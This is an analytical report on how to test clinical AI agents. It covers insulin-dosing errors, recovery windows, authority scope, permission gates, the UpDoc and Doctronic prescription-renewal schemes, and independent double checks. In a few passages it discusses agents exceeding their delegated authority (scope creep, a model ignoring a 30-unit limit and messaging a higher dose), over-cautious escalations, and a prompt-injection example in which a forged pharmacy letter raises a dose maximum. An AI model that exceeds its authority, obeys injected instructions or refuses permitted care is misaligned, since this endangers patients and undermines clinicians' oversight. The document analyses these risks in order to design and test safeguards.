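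In the study on the FDA label, the effect of Lantus ended a median of 24 hours after injection (range 10.8 to more than 24 hours). The researchers stopped observing at 24 hours, so the true median may be longer. A bigger dose also lasts longer. A *Case Report* on an overdose of concentrated glargine cites an earlier study that found 24 hours of activity after 0.3 units per kilogram and 30 hours after 0.4. Forty units is 0.4 units per kilogram for this patient, so the dose could act until about 4 am on Thursday. Her next injection is due on Wednesday at 10 pm, while Tuesday's is still working. Finding the error on Wednesday afternoon is still much better than not finding it, because the next injection is a separate action and still fully reversible then.

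For hypoglycaemia caused by the overdose, the label recommends oral carbohydrate if the episode is mild, and glucagon (a hormone that raises blood glucose) or intravenous glucose if it is severe. Even patients who seem to have recovered may need further observation and more carbohydrate, because the hypoglycaemia can return.

Reports of deliberate overdoses show the limits of this treatment. *Massive Levemir (Long-Acting) Insulin Overdose* (Oduru and Ahmad, 2012) describes a man who injected 2,100 units and had four symptomatic episodes in his first 12 hours in hospital, despite continuous glucose infusions. The patient in *Massive high-concentration long-acting insulin overdose with suicidal intent* (Popiołek, Bielun and colleagues, 2026) took 3,150 units and needed intravenous glucose for 11 days. Both doses were enormous, and neither case gives a reliable estimate of what 40 units would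 do. The extra 20 units might not harm a patient whose glucose has been high all week, but they might be dangerous on a night when she skips dinner.

*Intentional overdose with insulin*, a study of severe poisonings, found that a delay of more than six hours before the glucose infusion independently predicted a poor outcome, which gives a rough figure for how soon treatment has to start. The six hours do not transfer directly to a doubled dose. But a patient who injects at 10 pm and first measures her glucose at 7 am goes nine hours without a check, so whether the overdose is compensable in practice could depend on whether she has a glucose sensor with an alarm.

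Predicting when the danger will end is also hard. *Critical Low Catastrophe*, another case report, lists injection volume, blood supply at the injection site and poor kidney function among the factors that can change how long hypoglycaemia lasts after an overdose.

The time available to correct an error also depends on which insulin the agent gets wrong. According to the Lantus label, there have been reports of people receiving rapid-acting insulin by mistake. In a Tunisian series of 43 insulin poisonings (Habacha, Chatbri and colleagues, 2017, *Proceedings of Réanimation 2017*), symptoms began 1 hour 45 minutes after rapid-acting insulin (range 15 minutes to 2 hours). A morning phone call that comes in time for many glargine errors would come too late for an error with rapid-acting insulin.

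Whether a dose change is reversible therefore depends on the time, the drug, the patient and the setting. The same injection at 11 pm may be compensable for a woman whose husband is awake with glucagon in the fridge, and irreversible for a woman asleep alone. The reversibility of software actions also depends on context. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain form, reopening the tab recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in the version of Safari they tested. A single reversibility label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong in at least one of these browsers.

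### Hard cases

An antidote usually makes a drug's effects compensable rather than reversible. Naloxone can restore breathing within minutes after an opioid overdose, but it often wears off before a long-acting opioid such as methadone does, and the patient's breathing can then fail again. An antidote to a blood thinner can neutralise the drug but cannot remove blood that has already leaked into the brain. The antidote also has to be at hand, so an error by an opioid pump may be compensable on a hospital ward but irreversible in a house without naloxone.

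Whether a thrombolytic should be labeled reversible depends on which outcome the tester considers. Most stroke patients who receive one do not have a serious brain bleed, and for them the drug clears and leaves nothing to undo. For the few who do bleed, clinicians can try to restore clotting but cannot restore the damaged brain. It is sensible to label an action by the worst effect it could credibly have and leave the probability of that effect to the risk analysis. The form of the drug also matters, because a nurse can stop an hour-long infusion after ten minutes but cannot stop a single injection once it has been given.

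Suppose the insulin agent sends a message that wrongly tells a patient her kidneys are failing. The clinic can delete the message until she opens it, if the app allows that. After she has read it, deleting it does little, but a phone call can correct the mistake and calm her. Waghmare and Sufi would class the message as irreversible once delivered, because their scheme treats any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. This is too strict for medicine, where it would put an appointment reminder in the same class as a wrong-site operation. The frightening message is better classed as compensable, as long as somebody reaches the patient before she acts on it, for example by stopping her tablets.

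Disclosing a true diagnosis cannot be undone once the recipient has learned it. If an agent messages a patient's employer that she has HIV, the recovery window closes when he reads the message, and no apology or payment can make him forget it. Telling the patient herself is also irreversible, but she is entitled to know and may need treatment. An irreversible action can therefore be right, but its irreversibility is a reason to make sure beforehand that the diagnosis is correct and that this is a good way for her to hear it.

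A blood test does almost no harm by itself, but it can lead to harm weeks later. For example, an unnecessary test gives a slightly abnormal result, a doctor orders a scan to be safe, the scan shows a harmless spot on the lung, and a biopsy of the spot collapses the lung. Clinicians could have stopped at any point before the biopsy, so the recovery window was long. Detection usually fails in these cases because each step looks like good care given the one before it. A tester should label the blood test as compensable while follow-up can still be stopped, and record which further steps it tends to cause.

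The definitions apply only to actions, so they miss harm caused by delay. For example, an agent that books appointments for a clinic might give a next-morning slot to a teenager who reports sudden, severe pain in one testicle. The pain may come from a twisted testicle, which surgeons can usually save if they operate within about six hours. The only action in the log is a booking that anyone could cancel, but by morning he may have lost the testicle. To cover such harm, a tester has to treat both a decision to wait and a deadline missed without any decision as actions with their own recovery windows.

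### When it pays to wait

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the timing of irreversible decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area. Someone who preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, when more is known about its value, but someone who develops it cannot undo the development. Arrow and Fisher showed that the expected benefits of developing now must therefore cover the value of the lost option to wait as well as the ordinary costs, even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk.

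The same reasoning applies to the insulin agent. Suppose a patient's readings call for a higher dose, but her sensor may be faulty and she will fit a new one in the morning. Let *p* be the probability that the readings are right, *B* the benefit of the higher dose if they are, *L* the harm if they are wrong, and *c* the benefit lost through one night's delay. If the new sensor settles the question and the agent then acts only on good news, the expected values are:

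- Act tonight: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- Wait until morning: *p*(*B* − *c*)
- Gain from waiting: (1 − *p*)*L* − *pc*

With *p* = 0.9, *B* = 10, *L* = 50 and *c* = 1, in arbitrary units, acting tonight is worth 9 − 5 = 4. That is better than never raising the dose, but waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. An agent that raised the dose whenever the expected benefit was positive would therefore lose about half the available value.

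Waiting is attractive here because the information will arrive soon and could change the decision, and one more night of high glucose does little harm. If the new sensor would not arrive for two months, the case for waiting would be much weaker. If the agent could easily undo the higher dose at any time, *L* would be small and it might as well act tonight. An intermediate option is to raise the dose by 2 units instead of 20, which limits the harm if the readings are false.

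The reasoning changes when waiting is itself irreversible. In the example, waiting is worth less than acting once *c* exceeds about 5.6. If delay destroys the whole benefit, so that *c* equals *B*, waiting is worth nothing, while acting is still worth 4. Arrow and Fisher could favour delay because preserving the land kept both choices open, but a sick patient's options may disappear while the clinician waits.

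Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries in older people, can cut off the blood supply to the eye, and lost sight rarely returns. A biopsy can help confirm the diagnosis, but the result may take days. Doctors who strongly suspect the disease therefore start steroids straight away, since a few days of unnecessary steroids usually do much less damage than blindness. A biopsy soon after treatment starts can still show the disease. A device that withheld every treatment until the diagnosis was certain would leave some of these patients blind, yet it might look cautious in a test that counted only wrong actions.

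### Attempts to classify agents' actions

Published schemes for clinical AI agents grade actions by possible harm, and none appears to grade them by reversibility. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* uses four levels, from administrative work to direct or time-critical actions that may cause immediate harm. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends sorting permitted actions by clinical risk and patient impact, with thresholds for what an agent may do alone and what a clinician must approve. The first scheme's "time-critical" category is close to the idea of a short recovery window, but neither scheme gives a time limit for correcting an error.

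*PhysicianBench* (2026) provides a realistic list of actions to label. It tests AI agents on a server built to the data standard that major hospital record systems support. The agents can create medication orders, requests for tests and referrals, appointments, and messages to patients, but none of the listed tools cancels any of these. An agent with only those tools could not withdraw its own mistaken order, so someone else would have to correct every mistake.

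The most detailed classification outside medicine is by Waghmare and Sufi, who sort 536 software tools into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. An action is hard to recover if undoing it takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. An agent's order that only a pharmacist can stop would probably belong in this class, although it counts as reversible in the simpler threefold classification.

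They acknowledge that their evidence on how well people judge reversibility is weak. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and gave final ratings to 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft labels, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. An AI system had proposed 139 of the ratings, which Sufi approved in batches, so the 51 percent match does not measure agreement between independent judges. Some of the disagreement came from unclear boundaries, such as whether to assume that an outsider has seen a change. Clinicians could easily disagree in the same way about whether to assume that a patient has read a message.

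Waghmare and Sufi also compared their labels with those implied by simple flags that tool makers supply, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The labels differed for 118 of 481 tools. The flags cannot mark an action as compensable, which would be a serious gap in medicine because compensating for a drug's effects is often the best anyone can do once a patient has taken it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic's model Claude classified 998,481 tool requests from customers' agents, and 0.8 percent of them, about 8,000, appeared to be for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. This share is a poor guide to clinics because almost half of the requests came from software engineering. Claude also classified each request in isolation, often without information on whether it was real or part of a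 test. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy limits kept its staff from inspecting the underlying requests.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses reversibility to decide whether an agent may act. A human expert lists which actions undo or offset which others, and assigns each pair a confidence between 0 and 1. An action that can be fully undone scores that confidence, one that can only be offset scores the confidence multiplied by one minus the share of value lost, and an irreversible action scores zero. A sequence takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses anything below 0.80. For example, an action that can be offset with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 20 percent scores 0.76, so the program blocks it.

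In simulated customer service, this gate improved average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and industry. It helped weaker models with airline bookings, raising one model's score from 0.35 to 0.46. It often hurt stronger models, lowering one model's score from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. The scores measure only task completion, so the gate may have prevented some harm that they do not show. The results are still a warning for medicine, because few treatments can be fully reversed, and a device that blocked every action it could not undo would block much good care.

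*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve types of action by reversibility and consequence. It rates drafting a memo as fully reversible, writing an internal case note as reversible, and moving funds as irreversible. Labels by type are easy to apply and audit, but they ignore how an action's reversibility changes over time. The medical equivalent would give "prescribe insulin" the same label during the half hour the order is on hold and on the night after the injection.

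### What a usable criterion needs

A criterion needs a label for every action on the device's action surface, with the moment at which the label changes. For the insulin agent, the list is short:

| Action | Reversible until | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Message the patient | She opens it | Compensable by a call, unless she has already acted on it |
| Order a blood test | Somebody draws the blood | Compensable while clinicians can still stop the follow-up |
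| Change the basal dose | She injects it | Compensable with glucose until severe hypoglycaemia sets in |
| Send a prescription | She takes the first dose | Depends on the drug and the dose |

Failing to act needs its own row wherever the agent has a deadline, such as when it must pass on a patient's report of repeated low readings by a set time.

Each reversibility label needs a recovery window in minutes or hours, the remedy it refers to, and the patients it covers. The window should be based on the earliest onset of harm in the evidence. If symptoms can begin 15 minutes after a rapid-acting insulin, a window based on the typical 1 hour 45 minutes would leave some patients unprotected. The duration of the compensating treatment should be based on the slowest recoveries, since a few patients will still need glucose long after the median patient has recovered.

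The manufacturer also has to measure how long people and systems take to correct an error. It can plant wrong doses in a simulated clinic at all hours, including Sunday nights, without warning the staff, and time each case until the correction reaches the simulated patient. A written procedure that requires a response within an hour can't replace these measurements. The measured times apply only to clinics with similar staffing.

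The time from a planted error to its correction is a more informative measure than the number of injured patients, because injuries are harder to attribute to the agent. Severe hypoglycaemia also happens at correct insulin doses. In a five-year trial reported on the Lantus label, it affected 7.8 percent of patients with type 2 diabetes who took the drug. A handful of episodes in a small study could therefore come from the agent's errors or from ordinary treatment.

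The manufacturer needs a default for actions without a measured window. Waghmare and Sufi treat a request as irreversible if their program does not recognise it, and allow a more lenient label only for a stated reason. If a lenient label depends on a saved copy, the device must confirm that the copy exists before it acts. A clinical version could treat a dose change as irreversible unless the device has confirmed that the old dose is on file and that somebody can reach the patient before she injects. This default is safe for a routine insulin increase, which can wait a day. For a suspected case of giant cell arteritis, the tester also has to measure how long treatment can safely wait, because the patient could lose her sight if the extra check delays it.

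## The scope of authority given to the device

The authority given to a device determines which actions it can start, while reversibility determines how long people have to correct them. Manufacturers, clinicians and IT staff all call this authority the device's scope, but they often mean different things by the word, and a device can be within scope in one sense and outside it in another.

### Four meanings of scope

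| Meaning | Who sets it | For the insulin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The manufacturer, on the label | Adjust basal insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes |
| Delegated authority (authorisation scope) | The clinician, within the law | Up to 30 units a night for 140 named patients, until each one's next visit |
| Technical permissions | The clinic's IT department | Write any drug order for any patient of the clinic |
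| Behaviour | Nobody; it shows up in the log | The doses, orders and messages the agent has actually produced |

A doctor can give an agent authority to act outside its intended use. For example, she might switch it on for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent then has her approval and a working login, but its maker never tested it on such patients. According to the FDA, the label for UpDoc's app rules out this use.

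An agent's technical permissions can exceed the authority delegated to it. For example, a doctor may have approved doses up to 30 units while the agent's account will accept an order for 300. This difference can go unnoticed for years, until the agent misplaces a decimal point and the account accepts the wrong dose.

An agent may have permission to stop a patient's blood thinner without ever having used it. Six months of clean logs are weak evidence that it never will, because the circumstances that would prompt it may not have come up yet. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a 2026 guide for academic hospitals, describes how an unused permission can come into use. In its example, an agent authorised to route messages infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested. The guide calls this scope creep and notes that the agent is not malfunctioning.

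A device that stays within all four kinds of scope can still choose a bad dose, but the manufacturer has analysed that risk and the doctor has accepted it. A tester should look at the gaps first, because there the device can take actions whose risk nobody has assessed. Even with the gaps closed, the scope itself can be badly drawn. The renewal scheme in Utah described below, for example, had to drop two drugs from its approved list.

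### Least privilege and permissions in the health record

The standard remedy for excess permissions is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies to a faulty agent as much as to an intruder. They also advised basing access on a list of what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. If somebody forgets to include a drug on a list of permitted drugs, the agent has to ask a doctor before prescribing it, whereas the same omission from a list of forbidden drugs would let the agent prescribe it without asking.

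*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* says that many commercial tools request broad access to the EHR at installation because it simplifies integration. It advises hospitals to negotiate narrower access before they buy.

SMART on FHIR is the usual technical means of limiting a device's access to health records. FHIR is a data standard that divides a health record into types of resource, such as an Observation (a glucose reading, for example) or a MedicationRequest (a drug order). SMART is a method for granting software access to those resources. The software receives a token containing a list of permission strings, and the electronic health record (EHR) system checks the token at every request.

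In the current version of SMART, a permission string has three parts. The word before the slash sets whose data the software can reach, the next word names the type of resource, and the letters after the dot list the allowed operations: create, read, update, delete and search.

| Permission string | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `patient/Observation.rs` | Read and search one patient's measurements and test results |
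| `patient/MedicationRequest.crus` | Create, read, update and search one patient's drug orders |
| `system/MedicationRequest.crus` | Do the same with no user signed in, for every patient the EHR lets this software reach |

The insulin agent reviews 140 patients overnight, when no clinician has a record open, so it would normally use permission strings that begin with "system". These strings do not limit which patients' records the agent can access. The permission strings therefore protect patients least when the agent works most independently, and the clinic has to restrict access to particular patients through another EHR setting.

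A string can also include a filter, which could limit the agent to laboratory results, for example. The standard search fields for drug orders include the drug but not the dose, so a clinic whose EHR supports such filters could in principle confine the agent to one kind of insulin.

Least privilege can conflict with reversibility. If a clinic grants "create" but withholds "update", the agent can write a new insulin order but cannot cancel it, because cancelling means updating the order's status. A human then has to cancel any mistaken order. But an unrestricted "update" permission lets the agent change orders that doctors wrote. A careful clinic would let the agent cancel its own orders and use separate software to block it from changing anyone else's.

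### Limits that a permission cannot express

Suppose the doctor delegates dose changes to the insulin agent on four conditions. It may raise a dose by at most 2 units at a time and by at most 4 units in any seven days. It may never set a dose above 30 units, and it may not raise the dose within three days of a glucose reading below 70 mg/dL. No permission string can express these conditions, because a permission string controls access to a type of record, and the conditions depend on the numbers inside the record and on its history.

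The clinic or the manufacturer therefore needs another program, a gate, between the agent and the EHR. The gate holds the EHR token and the agent does not, so the agent cannot write to the record by any other route. When the agent requests 22 units, the gate works through these steps:

1. Confirm that the patient is on the doctor's list and that the approval has not expired.
2. Fetch the current dose from the EHR, without relying on any figure in the agent's request.
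3. Calculate the increase, here from 20 to 22 units, and add any other increases from the past seven days.
4. Look for glucose readings below 70 mg/dL in the past three days.
5. Write the new dose if it meets every limit, including the 30-unit maximum. Otherwise, refuse and send the case to the doctor.

The gate has to apply the 30-unit limit to the total of all active orders for basal insulin, including those for other brands. If the agent creates a second order for 20 units and leaves the first one active, each order is below the limit, but a patient who follows both will inject 40 units.

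The gate can also make the same error as the agent. In the example of the doubled dose, the agent turned a patient's 20 units into 40 because it used the wrong insulin strength. If the gate also used the wrong strength, it would calculate her current dose as 40 units and find no increase. The 30-unit maximum would still stop that request. But for a patient on 12 units, the same error would give 24, which is under the maximum, so the gate would approve it.

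The alternative to a gate is to write the conditions into the model's instructions. This takes minutes and can cover things that are hard to turn into a rule, such as not raising the dose of a patient who sounds unwell. But the model doesn't always follow its instructions. If it ignored the 30-unit limit in one of every 1,000 dose changes, and the clinic made 200 changes a week, it would exceed the limit about once every five weeks. A working gate would block every such dose. Testers can also check a gate directly by requesting exactly 30 units and then 31.

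A gate cannot evaluate free text, so it would not stop a message that tells a patient to inject 60 units. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by having ordinary software copy the dose from the medication list into every message, so the model never writes the number. Numerical limits belong in the gate, and clinical judgement that no rule can capture has to go in the instructions. Repeating the gate's limits in the instructions also helps, because an agent that keeps making requests the gate blocks will delay care.

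### Hard and soft limits in infusion pumps

Hospitals have long experience with dose limits in separate software. A smart infusion pump holds a drug library, in which the hospital's pharmacists set a range of doses for each drug. A nurse who enters a dose beyond a soft limit gets a warning, which she can override. If the dose is beyond a hard limit, the pump will not run until she enters another dose.

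In the systematic review *Benefits and Risks of Using Smart Pumps to Reduce Medication Error Rates*, Ohashi and colleagues (2014) concluded that hard limits were mainly responsible for intercepting errors. Soft limits were less effective because nurses often overrode them. The override rate varies with how tightly each hospital sets its limits. For comparison, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software for ordering medicines and reported that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of its drug warnings.

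A nurse who overrides a warning may be giving good care, because many warnings are wrong for the patient in question. But nurses who see frequent false warnings may learn to dismiss the correct ones too. In a controlled trial among heart surgery patients, Rothschild and colleagues (2005) found no significant fall in serious medication errors when the pumps' warnings were switched on. Nurses had often bypassed the drug library, and the researchers thought this might partly explain the result.

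A soft limit doesn't constrain an AI agent that can override a warning by confirming the dose itself, so the limit has to send the decision to a clinician. The insulin agent can also bypass a dose limit, much as the drug library was bypassed, because its free-text messages can reach the patient unchecked. Hard limits can delay treatment, since a patient who needs 34 units must wait until a doctor raises the maximum.

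### UpDoc

UpDoc, an app that adjusts insulin doses, has narrow authority. The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The maker's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, lists further limits. By default, no single change may exceed 20 percent in either direction, but the clinician can set a different limit. The app may raise a dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can lower the dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a clinician's review. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

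These rules make it easier to lower a dose than to raise one, which suits insulin. A limit on each change also needs a maximum dose, because repeated increases compound. Four increases of 20 percent take a dose of 20 units to 24, 28.8, 34.6 and then 41.5 units, more than double the starting dose. If the app raises the dose every three days, the fourth increase comes nine days after the first. d-Nav, the older calculator that UpDoc's maker compared it with, raises doses no more than once a week, so the same four increases would take at least three weeks.

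Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. It presents this as the best reading of the public evidence, and the official documents largely support it. The maker states that UpDoc bases its instructions solely on the protocol defined by the clinician. Patients enter data and receive instructions by voice or chat, and the software keeps its Conversation Service separate from its Clinical Service. The dosing logic also has to stay deterministic through later changes.

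But the documents do not mention a language model or explain how the app turns a patient's words into numbers. According to McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that its cleared software uses language models to talk to patients.

A deterministic protocol can only be as accurate as its inputs, which here come from the conversational layer. If a patient says "one eighteen" and the app records 180, the protocol may correctly calculate a dose increase for a reading she never had. The 20 percent limit would then protect her better than the deterministic logic, because it would keep a 20-unit dose from rising above 24. Testers should therefore measure errors in the recorded numbers as well as in the calculation.

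The FDA cleared UpDoc based on software, cybersecurity and usability testing and the comparison with d-Nav. UpDoc's maker did no clinical testing, so the FDA documents contain no evidence about patients' glucose or rates of hypoglycaemia. The device's narrow authority made this lighter evidence easier to accept but does not show that the limits are well chosen.

UpDoc's scope can also widen after clearance. The FDA-authorised change plan lets the company raise the maximum dose clinicians can configure, change the default glucose range, and add features such as carbohydrate counting, if each change passes the agreed tests. The company has to notify users, but a doctor who delegated authority under the old defaults may not notice that they have changed. Keeping each patient's approved limits in force until their doctor changes them would be safer.

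### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a US company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for residents of Utah. Its authority comes from the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The service reportedly started in December 2025 or January 2026. The system may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, but it may not start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan.

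The agreement's original list had 192 entries, from vitamins to treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances, a legal category that includes opioids and most drugs for attention deficit disorder. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the list also excludes injectable drugs and "pain management drugs". The second description is too broad, because the list includes ibuprofen and several stronger anti-inflammatories. It also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and diabetes tablets that can cause hypoglycaemia. Utah later removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

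To renew a prescription, the patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle or label. The system compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a network for electronic prescriptions, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and overdue blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

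The agreement phases out review by doctors in three stages:

| Stage | Cases | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Utah has since tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own and the Office's approval before it can advance. Under the original rule, 250 easy renewals of allergy tablets could have allowed unreviewed renewals of blood thinners.

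The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no pass mark. For a later renewal scheme run by another company, Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with the system on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. These thresholds are proper acceptance criteria, although agreement with doctors is only a proxy for good outcomes.

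In Doctronic's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time. The 97 percent figure is biased in the system's favor because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it.

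The sample was small and the reviewers worked with Doctronic, though Utah has begun an independent review. If the two schemes count agreement in the same way, 91 percent agreement would have fallen short of Legion's standard. Doctors also judged 31 percent of the system's clinical escalations overly cautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. Any such change would alter what the device does within its authority, so the earlier results would no longer apply.

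After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctors were still authorising every prescription, so this is little evidence of how the system would perform alone.

Doctors object to delegating refills to AI at all. The Utah Medical Board (2026), which learned of the scheme from the news, argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven board members signed a letter calling on the state to halt the scheme. The Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) correctly replied that a doctor approves every renewal in the first stage, but this does not address the objection to later stages.

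The dosing of apixaban, a common blood thinner, supports the board's argument. Many patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, take 5 milligrams twice a day. The US label halves the dose for anyone who meets two of three conditions: being at least 80, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a raised creatinine level, a sign of poor kidney function. A woman who weighs 55 kilograms meets one condition at 79 and two on her eightieth birthday. Renewing her old dose the next day would be wrong, even though it changes nothing in her treatment plan. Doctronic's system has no authority to lower the dose, so the only right action is to refer her. The system's interview might catch the problem, but the system does not read her clinic's record, which contains her weight and kidney results. In May 2026, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require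 access to that record.

The case for the scheme is that delayed renewals also harm patients. A patient who runs out of apixaban while waiting for an appointment loses her protection against stroke, and most of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors. A fair test would compare the system with what happens to such patients now, and count missed doses as well as wrong renewals.

The Utah Office of AI Policy has a stated policy close to a reversibility criterion. It says it becomes more reluctant to test a use as the possible harm from an error grows more serious and harder to reverse. Blood thinners fit this policy badly, because a major bleed may be impossible to reverse. The stronger defence for including them is that refusing to renew them is also dangerous.

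### Whether software may prescribe

Software has no general right to prescribe in the United States. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to prescribe, and *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that state laws also restrict prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah agreed only not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for twelve months, and federal law still applies. A licensed doctor remains the prescriber of record, and injured patients can still sue.

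In the Utah Office of AI Policy agreement, the state promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a clinician whose only role in a prescription renewal is to be the named prescriber. The Office says that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are unchanged, but under this agreement a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who never looked at the case. Anyone testing such a system should ask what the named clinician checked.

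UpDoc has FDA clearance as a device and leaves the treatment plan to a clinician, while Doctronic authorises prescriptions under a Utah state waiver, without FDA clearance. In January the FDA declined to comment on the Utah scheme and said it was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

Some legislators want a clearer rule. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill would require both of the permissions that UpDoc and Doctronic hold separately. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states are preparing bills to license medical AI services, and Texas and Wyoming have waiver schemes like Utah's, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты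 без надзора человека*, a Russian-language summary of Associated Press reporting. A licence would settle who may delegate authority to software, but clinics would still need a way to keep the software within that authority.

### Whether agents keep to their scope

Most published tests of whether agents obey limits come from outside medicine, and many used models that are now outdated, but the tests' methods are still useful.

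*τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) gave agents a set of tools and a written company policy, which might forbid changes to the cheapest airline tickets, for example, and had them serve simulated customers. The best agents at the time completed fewer than half the tasks, and on retail tasks they succeeded in all eight repeated trials less than a quarter of the time. Some failures were incomplete work rather than breaches of policy. The repetition is the most valuable part of the test, because an agent that obeys a limit 90 percent of the time has only a 43 percent chance of obeying it eight times in a row, if the trials are independent.

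Long conversations make models less reliable. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) reports that performance fell by an average of 39 percent when a task's instructions were spread over several messages instead of given all at once. The models tended to settle on an early assumption and stick to it. The study measured the quality of answers, not obedience to limits, but the insulin agent could fail in a similar way if a patient mentions in her third message that she has stopped eating dinner and asks about her dose in her twentieth.

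Misleading inputs are a separate danger. In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti and colleagues tested prompt injection by hiding instructions in emails and other material that agents had to read for their work, and the agents sometimes followed them. In medicine, a pharmacy's letter might include a line saying that the doctor has raised the patient's maximum to 60 units. The outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system also found potential weaknesses, although the Utah Office of AI Policy judged that its safeguards greatly reduce the likelihood of harm to ordinary users.

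For the insulin agent, a tester can combine these methods. Some simulated patients press for a higher dose over thirty messages, claim that the doctor has agreed, or send documents with false limits. Others make ordinary requests that the agent should grant, because the FDA's proposed benchmark for scope also counts excessive refusal as a failure, according to Innolitics. The tester then counts the out-of-scope requests the agent makes and how many of them take effect.

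If the agent requests more than 30 units in 12 conversations and the gate refuses every request, the device passes a criterion that no such dose ever reaches the record. But the requests show that the model does not keep to the limit by itself. The tester should therefore read every message the model sent in those conversations, because the gate did not check them and the model may have told a patient to inject the higher dose.

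## Independent confirmation before an irreversible step

A gate enforces the limits that a doctor sets, but an action within those limits can still be wrong for the patient, especially if the agent and the gate rely on the same faulty data. If the action cannot be undone, a person or system that would not make the same mistake has to catch the error before the agent acts.

### What makes a confirmation independent

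The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit organisation that advises hospitals on double checks, defines an independent double check in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* as one in which two people check the work separately, without knowing each other's results. For a device that takes actions, the checker needs separate data, separate reasoning, no sight of the first answer, and the authority and time to refuse. Suppose the insulin agent applies the wrong insulin strength and mistakenly raises a dose from 20 to 40 units, and a pharmacist has to approve the change.

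She needs data that the agent did not use. She will also arrive at 40 if she reads the same wrong strength on the same screen. If she instead phones the patient and asks what number the patient dials on her insulin pen each night, the answer is 20.

She also needs to check the dose by a different method from the agent's. If she repeats the agent's conversion from millilitres to units, she could repeat its mistake. She can avoid the conversion by asking whether a patient who took 20 units yesterday has any reason to take 40 tonight.

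The pharmacist should not see the agent's answer until she has reached her own. Seeing "40 units: approve?" on a screen encourages her to look for reasons why 40 is right. Researchers call this kind of check primed. Instead, she can enter the dose she would give, and ordinary software then compares the two numbers and releases the order only if they match.

Finally, the person confirming the step needs the authority and time to refuse. A junior nurse may not correct a senior one, and a pharmacist with forty approvals to finish before lunch will not call anyone to question one. This condition concerns power rather than independence, but an independent check protects the patient only if the person making it can stop the step.

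Few checkers fully meet all four conditions. Even a pharmacist who works from the patient's own account depends on the patient's memory. A manufacturer should therefore record in the safety file what each checker shares with the device, and not just write "independently confirmed".

### Notifications, clicks and later review

Several other arrangements can look like confirmation in a product description. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the clinician does nothing.

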